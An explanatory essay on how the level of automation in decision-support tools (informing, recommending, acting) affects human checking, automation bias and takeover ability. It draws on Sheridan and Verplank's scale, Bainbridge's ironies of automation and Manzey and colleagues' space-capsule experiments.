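# How the Level of Automation in Decision-Support Tools Affects Human Oversight and Complacency

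## What it means for a system to inform, recommend or act

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person used to do. A decision-support system automates some of the work of making a decision. It may collect the facts, interpret them, propose a choice or carry the choice out. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who are getting worse, and pilots and plant operators have worked with them for decades. Because these systems make mistakes, the organisations that run them usually have a person watch the output and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI systems as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when a risk requires it.

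A common claim is that people stay more engaged with a system that only informs them than with one that acts for them. The idea is older than present-day AI. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of people controlling a changing process with various amounts of computer help, describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke make a similar argument about AI advice: more automation makes it harder to keep a decision-maker mentally engaged. They suggest keeping automation low where the purpose is to support a person's judgement. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, and they grant that a low level of automation does not guarantee engagement.

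These two versions differ slightly, since one favours the middle of the range and the other the lower part. Finding out whether either is right requires ways to describe how much the machine does and what the person still does.

### The ten-level scale

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Completely autonomous robots for such work did not exist, so they set out the arrangements between a person doing everything and a machine doing everything. Their original table ran to three pages. Later writers usually copy a condensed version, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) do in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The right-hand column below is an addition that sorts the levels into informing, recommending and acting.

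| Level | What the computer does | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Between informing and recommending |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Between informing and recommending |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommending |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Acting |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Acting |
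| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Acting |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Acting |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Acting |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Acting |

At levels 4 and 5, nothing happens until the person agrees. At level 4, the person must also carry out the action or order it, which takes some work and gives them another chance to notice a mistake. From level 6 upwards, the machine goes ahead if the person does nothing. The machine does the same work at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in what the person hears about it afterwards.

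The title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a rating applies to one step of a job. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, can be fully autonomous at holding the flow rate a nurse has set but play no part in choosing the drug. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough, and that researchers nonetheless applied the scale to whole activities in complex systems. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

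### Four stages and one patient

All ten levels concern options for action, so an alarm that sounds when a patient's blood pressure drops and software that outputs a diagnosis do not fit naturally among them. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) included such systems by dividing a task into four functions, which later writers call stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A machine can take over any amount of each stage, from none to all, and a single system can have a different level of automation at each.

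Suppose a hospital patient's condition is getting worse. At the gathering stage, a monitor detects an abnormal reading and alerts the doctor, who must then work out what is wrong. At the analysis stage, software combines that reading with other symptoms and outputs a diagnosis, and the doctor decides on a treatment. At the selection stage, the software names the treatment, such as one drug at one dose, and the doctor has to order it. At the last stage, an automated infusion pump delivers the drug. A system that stops at the alert or the diagnosis is an informing aid. One that names the treatment is a recommending aid, and one that also runs the pump is an acting system.

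The level of automation can vary within each stage. Diagnostic software may list five possible illnesses or only one. The pump may wait for the doctor's approval, or it may start by itself unless the doctor stops it within a minute. The stages can also be automated separately. A doctor can choose a treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis, or software can choose the treatment automatically once the doctor has made the diagnosis.

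An aid that only informs still counts as automation under the usual definitions. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. A definition from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, includes functions that a device performs only in part. A ward list that puts the sickest patients at the top fits both definitions, since somebody used to do that sorting. A display that shows only the abnormal readings also fits both.

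Filtering options can restrict a person's choice more than recommending one does. A program that shows a doctor three of ten treatments and hides the rest is at level 3, lower on the scale than a program that recommends one treatment but leaves all ten on the screen. Yet the doctor using the first program cannot choose any of the seven hidden treatments. Johnson and colleagues question whether the levels form a true order, because whoever filters the options may hold the power.

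Comparing informing with acting, as the claim about engagement does, therefore means comparing two amounts of automation. Even if people oversee an informing aid better than an acting system, they may still be less attentive than people with no aid.

Whether an AI tool informs or recommends also depends on what its user has to decide, so a description of the software alone is not enough to classify it. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that analyzes brain scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. For an emergency doctor choosing a treatment, that output is information. But for a radiologist whose whole task is to say whether there is bleeding, a probability of 97% comes close to being the answer.

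On either reading, much AI advice goes beyond informing. Holmberg and colleagues observe that many AI decision tools "recommend and defend", meaning they give a recommendation and then explain it. They offer no count, so saying that most tools work this way would be a reasonable guess. They also describe two alternatives. *Evaluative AI* presents evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any, which makes it an informing aid with a fairly high level of automated analysis. The *Reflection Machine* asks decision-makers about their own reasoning and makes no recommendation.

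### Degree of automation

To compare whole systems, researchers combine stage and level into a single rank order called the *degree of automation*. Each system has four levels, one for each stage. System B has a higher degree than system A if B's level is at least as high as A's at every stage and higher at one or more. If each system works at only one stage, and both work at the same level, the system at the later stage ranks higher. The second rule is a convention about what counts as "more" automation, so anyone who rejects it will also reject some of the rankings.

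Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by degree of automation, because nobody has found a common unit for levels at different stages. For example, software that diagnoses automatically but offers no treatment has a high level at an early stage, while software that only lists possible treatments, without an automated diagnosis, has a low level at a later stage. For the same reason, one cannot call a system twice as automated as another, or treat the step from an alert to a diagnosis as equal in size to the step from a recommendation to a pump that acts automatically.

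The lumberjack hypothesis holds that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The claim about informing and acting is narrower because it concerns only the stage of automation. Two systems that both act, one only after approval and the other without it, differ in degree but not in stage. An experiment comparing them could therefore support the lumberjack hypothesis without testing the narrower claim.

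Some researchers doubt that the stages describe real work well. In a response to comments by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on the steps of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They find the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations frustrating. The vocabulary can still describe what a machine does, even if it proves a poor guide to how people respond.

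### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a nurse on a busy shift stops looking at an infusion pump's flow rate because it has always been right. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself, as when a doctor reads "pneumonia" on the screen and does not open the X-ray.

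Complacency is harder to measure than it looks because it means checking less than the situation calls for. Someone who rarely checks a device may be using their attention sensibly if the device almost never fails and a failure could do little harm. Researchers therefore need to work out how many checks the situation called for before they can treat a low count as evidence of complacency.

A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong output, as when a doctor orders a harmful dose because the software recommended it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks internal bleeding because no alert sounded. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, reports that automation bias leads to both errors when decision aids are imperfect, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The review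 treats complacency and bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues instead distinguish two machine faults, incorrect advice and missing advice, and say that incorrect advice triggers automation bias.

Any of the three kinds of system can lead to either omission or commission errors. If an informing aid raises a false alarm and the doctor treats the patient because of it, the doctor has made a commission error. The distinction is less clear with acting systems, because a person can follow a wrong output by doing nothing. For example, if the pump announces a wrong dose and nobody vetoes it within the minute allowed, the pump delivers the drug. This is by definition a commission error, though it looks like an omission to an observer. An experiment that compares commission errors between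 informing and acting systems therefore counts actions in one group and failures to intervene in the other.

### Four things called oversight

"Oversight" has at least four meanings in this field, and a result about one supports few conclusions about the others. All four concern a person who watches a system while it runs, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. They distinguish it from the slower work of developers who follow a system's behaviour over many cases and of officers who enforce rules and contracts.

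*Authority to overrule* is the power to reject or stop what the machine proposes or does. It depends more on how the work is set up than on the person, so one can assess it by checking whether there is a stop control, whether the person sees the output before or after the action, and how long the interval is. Legal definitions of human involvement depend partly on these points. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise an argument by Sterz and colleagues that overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which a drunk or exhausted overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Authority supplies only the first of these. For example, a doctor may be entitled to change a recommended dose but never look at the chart.

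By "engaged", people usually mean *time and attention spent checking*. Researchers measure it by timing how long a person takes before accepting an output, logging which source records the person opens, or tracking eye movements. Spending more time on checking does not necessarily make it more effective. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which participants reviewed the grades an AI model had given to student answers. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often went through every test one by one, and they described that approach as ineffective and frustrating.

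*Success in catching wrong outputs* is easiest to measure when the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong, often because the experimenter planted them. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects, and the false-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. Both are needed because a person who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless as an overseer.

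A count of overrides is of little use without these two rates. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a doctor who rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones has a catch rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 10%. Another doctor who rejects 15 recommendations at random will catch, on average, 1.5 of the 10 wrong ones. Both doctors have an override rate of 15%, so they look the same in hospital or office records that hold only that figure. A low override rate is also ambiguous, since it might result from a passive doctor or a good machine. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word *synergy* for cases in which people correct enough of the wrong outputs, and leave enough of the right ones alone, that person and machine together do better than either would separately.

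*Ability to take over* is how well a person can do the task when the automation stops. Experimenters measure it by switching the automation off, with or without warning, and recording how quickly and how well the person works by hand, known as return-to-manual performance. They may also measure situation awareness, meaning whether the person knows the current state of the system and where it is heading, for instance by pausing a simulation to ask about it. Good situation awareness should help with a takeover but does not guarantee a successful one. A doctor can know exactly what is happening to a patient and still be out of practice at calculating the dose. Taking over is more demanding for someone who loses an acting system, and must resume work the machine had been doing, than for someone who loses an informing aid and has been choosing and carrying out the actions all along. Measuring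 how much either loss harms performance requires a comparison group that has worked by hand throughout.

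## Why people might check an acting system less

Most explanations of poor oversight come from research on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where an operator watches a machine that is nearly always right. Some explanations concern how often the operator checks the machine, while others concern whether the operator would recognise a fault or could take over after one. An operator might therefore check an acting system as often as an aid that only informs, and still be less able to take over.

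### How attention drifts from a reliable machine

Parasuraman and Manzey's influential account of complacency, in their 2010 review of the research, begins with competition for attention. Someone who oversees a machine usually has other work, and checking the machine leaves less time for it. A nurse may have to watch one infusion pump while looking after five other patients.

In their model, people are more inclined to rely on a machine the more reliable and consistent it is, and the more they trust technology in general. Whether this inclination changes their behaviour depends on their workload and their state at the time, including their motivation. If their behaviour does change, the nurse looks at the pump less often, or glances at the display without taking in the number, so she knows less about what the pump is doing. This usually has no consequence because the pump is right, but when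 it is wrong, she misses the fault or acts on a false reading.

Experience then changes how inclined the nurse is to check. After each shift without trouble, skipping the check seems safer, and she checks less the next time. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this to what other psychologists call learned carelessness. Noticing a fault has the opposite effect because it lowers her trust, but this seldom happens when faults are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump goes wrong with one patient in 200. About 61% of nurses who have each treated 100 patients will not have met a fault, and those who have stopped checking will miss some of the faults that do occur.

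The review found complacency where several tasks competed for attention, and practice alone did not remove it. But busy people do not always rely on automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) quotes an older observation by Sinaiko that people let a computer assign most of the work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Bainbridge takes this as a sign that people's opinion of the computer's abilities also affects how much they rely on it.

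In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk given at NASA, Wickens (2021) describes a related model that predicts where people look. Whether someone looks at a display depends on how much it stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how often something on it changes, and how valuable the task is. People rarely look at a display that seldom changes and sits off to one side, even if they know it matters. A display for a reliable pump could easily be like this.

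The attentional model applies to systems that inform as well as systems that act, and a very reliable alarm could produce more complacency than an unreliable pump. But a nurse who sets the dose by hand has to read the display to do her job, and she loses that reason to look when the pump sets the dose itself. The model therefore supports the claim that people check acting systems less than informing ones, but only indirectly.

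### When skipping a check is sensible

To judge how many checks a situation calls for, one can compare what a check saves with what it costs. A check is worth making when

**p × d × L > c**

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches a wrong output, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the check.

The numbers in this example are invented. Software recommends drug doses and gets one in 200 wrong. A doctor who compares the dose with the patient's chart catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each one missed leads to 1,000 minutes of extra care. A check saves 0.005 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 4 minutes on average and takes 2, so the doctor should check. At a second hospital, the software gets only one dose in 1,000 wrong. A check there saves 0.8 minutes on average and still takes 2, so the doctor can reasonably skip it. Checking saves time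 overall when the error rate is above c ÷ (d × L), where c is the time a check takes, d is the share of errors it catches, and L is the time lost to each missed error. Here that threshold is 2 ÷ 800, or one in 400.

If neither doctor ever checks, their records look identical, but only the doctor at the first hospital is complacent.

Checking can also do harm, because people sometimes reject a correct output. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses a similar calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, and it counts false alarms as well as misses. Suppose the doctor at the first hospital rejects 1% of the correct doses when checking, and each mistake wastes 100 minutes. The average saving then falls from 4 minutes to about 3, so the check is still worth making.

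The formula leaves out several things. Doctors do not know the error rate and have to estimate it from experience, which may mislead them if they seldom check. Errors are also more likely in unusual cases, such as a dose for a child with kidney failure, so a doctor who checks only those cases may be overseeing the software well. Finally, checking keeps doctors in practice, which is useful even when the dose is right.

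Researchers can also use quite different standards for how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scores how people divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, and by that standard, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently. In the simpler formula above, high reliability would be a reason to look less, so the same behaviour could count as complacent by one standard and sensible by the other.

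The formula also suggests reasons other than carelessness why people might check an acting system less. With an informing aid, the doctor has to read the chart anyway to choose a dose, so comparing it with the software's output takes little extra time. With an acting system, the doctor has to open the chart just to check. If this raises the time for a check from 2 minutes to 5, the check takes longer than the 4 minutes it saves. A late check is also less useful because it prevents only part of the harm, for example when the pump has already delivered half the drug.

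On the other hand, someone may still catch a wrong recommendation before it reaches the patient, such as the pharmacist who fills the order. If a pump starts as soon as the doctor presses "approve", that may be the last chance to catch a mistake, so a check at that point is more valuable. Whether acting systems need more or less checking therefore depends on the details of the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

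The formula assumes that a check has some chance of catching an error. Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this for people who only watch. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where operators monitored automatic controls and had to take over if these failed.

Manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An expert who has spent years watching an automated process may no longer be able to control it like an expert. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the process, which requires more skill than normal. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

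Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what a process is doing before taking control of it. People who control a process by hand remember their recent decisions and predictions, and use them to judge what is likely to happen next. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act without that preparation.

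Watching a system is hard in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens there. She concludes that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She adds that making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

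Her most serious objection is that designers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure those decisions are right. If the computer works faster and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her related point that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for. Frequent checks by such monitors would not make a system much safer.

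Bainbridge also had doubts about systems that do less. She argued that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. She wondered whether operators would learn much about a plant from displays so clear that they required no thought. Manual control does not guarantee good monitoring either, since operators may be poor at noticing changes in anything they are not controlling.

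Her argument implies that informing aids should preserve more skill than acting systems but could still weaken it. She drew on industrial experience and scattered studies, and did not compare the three kinds of system directly. Her argument also applies best to people whose whole job has become monitoring, because a doctor who hands one decision in twenty to an acting system still gets practice from making the rest.

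### Remembering what one has worked out

Memory research offers a more specific reason why people might lose track of a task that a machine performs. Slamecka and Graf's *The Generation Effect* reports five experiments comparing people's memory for words they had produced themselves with their memory for words they had only read. People remembered the self-produced words better in all five, a result psychologists call the generation effect. In a typical experiment, a participant sees "open – cl____" and has to supply "close", while other pairs are already complete.

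People reliably remember items they generate better than items they read, and the effect is moderate in size. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, estimated the difference at 0.40 standard deviations. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) combined 126 articles and estimated that people remembered 58.1% of items they generated and 47.8% of items they read. The gap was about 14 percentage points when the same people did both, but only about 7 points when separate groups did each. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for a workplace where staff use the same system all day.

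Wickens applies the effect to automation, arguing that when a machine acts in a person's place, the person becomes less aware of the state of the system and slower to understand what has gone wrong. This is plausible, but it stretches the evidence, because remembering a word from a list is much simpler than keeping track of a patient whose condition is changing. Even in memory experiments, McCurdy and colleagues found no effect for meaningless letter strings, and people remembered visual details, such as the colour of the print, slightly better when they had only read the words.

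If the effect does carry over, the largest loss of memory should come between tools that inform and tools that recommend, because that is where the person stops producing the answer. A doctor who receives a diagnosis still has to work out the treatment, while one who receives a recommended treatment mostly reads the answer, even if the doctor places the order. There should be little further loss when the machine also acts.

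Choosing from a shortlist of three treatments may give a doctor some benefit to memory, but less than devising a plan would, because it leaves the doctor less freedom. McCurdy and colleagues found that people remembered 64.2% of what they had generated under loose instructions, but 52.8% when the task left them little choice about the answer.

### The lumberjack hypothesis and the break-even point

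The lumberjack hypothesis, which combines several of these ideas, is that a higher degree of automation helps more in routine work but hurts more when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher trees stand, the harder they fall. "Failure" here includes cases where a machine works as its designers intended but does something its user did not expect.

Wickens describes three ways people respond poorly when automation fails. They may miss the failure because they have stopped monitoring. They may notice it but not understand it, because they have not been making the decisions and cannot see what the automation is doing. Or they may understand it but lack the manual skill to respond. He expects the first time the automation fails to be the worst, since nobody is prepared for it.

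The hypothesis also covers differences among informing aids. A cockpit display that shows only the most threatening aircraft has a higher degree of automation than one that shows all nearby traffic, so it should help the pilot more when it picks the right aircraft and do more harm when it picks the wrong one. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments has since tested the hypothesis across different degrees of automation.

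Wickens considers two remedies. One is to lower the degree of automation so that people make more of the responses themselves, which would also sacrifice some of the benefit in routine operation. The other is to make the automation transparent by showing what it is doing and why, along with the raw data it uses. Transparency should reduce the harm from failures without reducing the benefit if people cope badly because they cannot see what is going on, but it will help less if they cope badly because they are out of practice.

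Even if the hypothesis is right, an acting system may still be the better choice when failures are rare enough. Suppose that it saves *G* per case compared with an informing aid when it works, that it costs an extra *H* per case when it fails, and that both systems fail equally often. The two break even when the failure rate equals

**G ÷ (G + H)**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pump that adjusts its own dose saves a nurse 3 minutes per patient when it works, compared with a display that leaves the dose to her. When the pump fails, she notices late and has lost track of the patient's condition, so dealing with the failure takes her 597 minutes longer than dealing with a failure of the display would. The break-even failure rate is 3 ÷ (3 + 597), or one in 200. If the pump fails with one patient in 500, it saves an average of 1.8 minutes per patient, but if it fails with one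 in 100, it adds an average of 3 minutes.

More automation should increase both G and H, so a hospital can't choose which system to buy from the lumberjack hypothesis alone. If both doubled, the break-even rate would remain one in 200. If a more transparent display cut H to 297 minutes, the break-even rate would rise to one in 100, and the hospital could tolerate twice as many failures.

This calculation treats H as fixed, but H may grow as failures become rarer and people lose practice. Suppose engineers improve the pump until it fails with one patient in 1,000, but the nurses are now so out of practice that they lose 2,997 minutes to each failure. The break-even rate is then also one in 1,000, so the more reliable pump saves no time on average. Bainbridge made a similar point: the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators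 so rarely get to intervene.

### Reasons to expect little difference, or the reverse

A request for approval might make people check an acting system more, though systems that act without approval lack this benefit. An informing aid can show a worrying result without requiring a response, whereas a pump that waits for approval forces the doctor to stop and decide. The doctor also knows that the pump will act as soon as they approve. Requests should help most when they are rare and the doctor has time to look at the evidence. If one appears every few minutes, pressing "approve" may become as automatic as copying numbers into Bainbridge's log.

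The main difference could also lie between aids that inform and aids that recommend. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which is called anchoring. A doctor who sees a recommended dose of 10 mg may look for reasons why 10 mg is right and never make an independent estimate. In that case, the recommendation has already harmed the doctor's judgement, whether the doctor or the pump then delivers the drug. Some aids that inform could have a similar effect, since a single displayed diagnosis may anchor a doctor as firmly as a recommended treatment.

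Letting the system act may even improve oversight by giving people more time for it. Bainbridge describes a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots with an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots from flying and gave them time to think. Lorenz and colleagues found a comparable benefit in a laboratory experiment where the system acted subject to approval or veto. However, the attentional model implies that people may well spend the spare time on other work instead of checking.

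In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He argues that Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale encourages this assumption by putting human control at one end and full automation at the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions, so a system can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, automates fine movements and lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

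Shneiderman recommends combining high automation with high human control for complex tasks that people do not yet understand well. He accepts less human control in some cases, such as an airbag, which has to open before anyone could approve it, or a safety lock that prevents a deadly mistake by stopping a pilot from using reverse thrust in the air. One of his examples of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The manual did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. In his view, the fault was that designers withheld control they could have given pilots without making the software do less.

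His examples show that the combination is possible, but he reports no experiment testing whether people with more control also check more. Control, as he uses the word, includes the authority to overrule the machine and the means to steer it, and a person can have both without using them. Checking is also easier when mistakes are visible. Someone using an automatic camera can see that a picture is blurred and take another, but a doctor who can stop a pump at any moment may have no quick way to tell that the dose is wrong.

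## Laboratory experiments that compare informing, recommending and acting aids

Experimenters can test these theories by giving several groups the same job with different aids, letting the aids work correctly for a while, and then making them fail. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did this with an informing aid, a recommending aid and an acting aid, and included a group that worked by hand. They measured checking, errors and takeover in the same people, so their experiment can show whether the three are related.

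### The simulated space capsule

Participants supervised a simulated life-support system that keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. Its five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and normally run automatically. Occasionally a fault occurs in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem, such as a leaking or jammed valve or a sensor that gives false readings. A red alarm light comes on, and the participant has to identify which of nine possible faults it is and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the participant has to control the affected subsystem manually in the meantime. If the participant orders the wrong repair, the light stays red and the fault continues.

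Most of the evidence in the simulation, including tank levels, gas flows and history graphs, appears only when the participant clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. The computer logged every click, so the experimenters knew what each person had looked at before ordering a repair. They had also worked out which readings are needed to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults require two readings, and the moderately complex ones require three or four. The most complex require two readings and two test interventions, because the readings alone leave two possible diagnoses. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so other work competed for their attention.

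The 56 participants were engineering students, with 14 in each group. When the alarm came on, the informing aid displayed only a diagnosis, and the participant did the rest. The recommending aid displayed a diagnosis and a list of actions for the participant to carry out. The acting aid displayed the same information but carried out the actions itself once the participant confirmed, which puts it at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

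Participants spent one day learning to diagnose and manage the faults by hand, and all of them passed a test. The next day they worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six matched faults. Everyone worked by hand in blocks 1 and 5, and three of the groups had their aids in blocks 2 to 4. The aids diagnosed all 18 regular faults correctly. At the end of block 4, the experimenters added another fault, which the aids diagnosed wrongly. They had told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

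### Faster decisions or less checking?

All three aids helped when they worked correctly. Participants with an aid correctly diagnosed nearly 100% of the regular faults in blocks 2 to 4, compared with 91% for those without one. The acting aid helped the most.

| | Informing aid | Recommending aid | Acting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from alarm to correct repair order | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
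| Average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Participants who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Oxygen stayed in range longer with the acting aid because that aid controlled the oxygen during repairs. Its users got better at remembering the carbon dioxide records as soon as they had the aid, while users of the other two aids improved more slowly. Users of the acting aid also reported the largest drop in workload.

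The shorter time to a repair order is harder to interpret. All three aids gave the same help with working out the fault, yet people with the acting aid ordered the repair more than seven seconds sooner. Manzey and colleagues count this as better performance. But they also use the time from the alarm to the first repair order to measure checking, and by that measure users of the acting aid checked less than users of the informing aid. If the first repair order is correct, as it nearly always was in these blocks, the two measures cover the same interval, so the same difference counts as both better performance and less checking. Some of the difference may reflect neither, because confirming a plan probably takes less time than opening a menu and choosing a repair.

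The click log is a better measure of how much participants checked. In all three groups, participants carried out an average of 93.5% of the steps needed to confirm a diagnosis, and this figure did not fall over the three blocks. They opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but this was hardly complacent, since they could confirm the diagnosis without them.

The kind of aid affected the completeness of checking only for the most complex faults. For those, users of the acting aid left out more of the necessary steps than the other two groups did, usually opening the readings but skipping the test interventions. Manzey and colleagues suggest that because these participants never had to work the controls after ordering a repair, they got out of the habit and stopped working them during checks too. Effort may also have played a part, because the test was extra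 work for someone who otherwise only had to press "confirm".

These results give some support to the claim that people engage less with acting systems. However, the difference in completeness appeared only in the hardest checks, and the difference in time can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Who followed the wrong diagnosis

When the aids displayed the wrong diagnosis, 42.9% of the informing group, 50% of the recommending group and 35.7% of the acting group followed it, or 18 of the 42 people who had an aid. Only one of the 14 people working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. The informing aid therefore gave no measurable protection compared with the other two. The acting group, which had spent the least time checking, made the fewest errors of the three aided groups.

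Nearly all the participants' repair orders for the regular faults were right, so few participants can have rejected correct diagnoses. Greater suspicion of all diagnoses in one group therefore does not explain the difference between the groups.

Each group had only 14 people, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence on some questions than on others. If the groups did not really differ, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 of 42 against 1 of 14 would be about 2%, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. This is fairly good evidence that a wrong diagnosis on the screen misleads people who would have found the fault by themselves.

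Chance could easily account for the differences between counts of five, six and seven, but these counts do not show that the aids are equally safe. If seven of 14 people err with one aid, the number with another aid would have to fall to one for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If an informing aid halved the error rate from 50% to 25%, an experiment would need about 58 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the informing and acting aids runs from about 26 percentage points fewer errors with the informing aid to about 38 points more.

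Each participant also saw only one wrong diagnosis, after 18 correct ones. The result therefore applies to an aid's first failure, which the lumberjack hypothesis predicts will be the worst, and is weak evidence about aids that users see fail every week.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to identify the error, and these readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. The other seven had not checked it.

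While the aid was right, the people who later caught its error and those who missed it spent about equally long on each reading. When the readings did not fit the diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues conclude that many of those who missed it were still checking the readings but had stopped paying attention to what they saw. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator but still made errors about which mode it was in.

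Alternatively, these participants may have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway. To find out, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, who all used the acting aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the participant then answered questions about which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown.

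Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary evidence. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 people who caught the error, only four had trouble recalling the necessary evidence.

Three of the four who misreported the evidence said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It had actually been much lower. They may never have taken the number in, or they may have read it correctly, forgotten it, and later inferred it from the diagnosis. Questions asked afterwards cannot fully separate these two possibilities, but in both cases the number had no effect on their decision.

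Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Records of what people opened therefore don't establish that oversight is effective. Doctors at a hospital might always open a patient's chart before approving a dose, as its rules require and its software confirms, and still approve wrong doses with the contrary evidence on their screens. Bainbridge's objection to written logs applies here too. A better sign would be whether doctors spend longer on charts that conflict with the software's dose, but the hospital would need to know which charts those are.

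### What one experienced failure changes

The second experiment also tested whether experiencing one failure makes people more careful. Half of the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave every participant either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The counts below show how many people followed that final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
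|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, nine of the 44 people who had not experienced an earlier failure of the aid followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. This difference is just significant at the usual 5% level, but only 11 people made the error. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. This does not fit the idea that people become steadily more careless as an aid keeps working, although two hours may be too short for the effect to appear.

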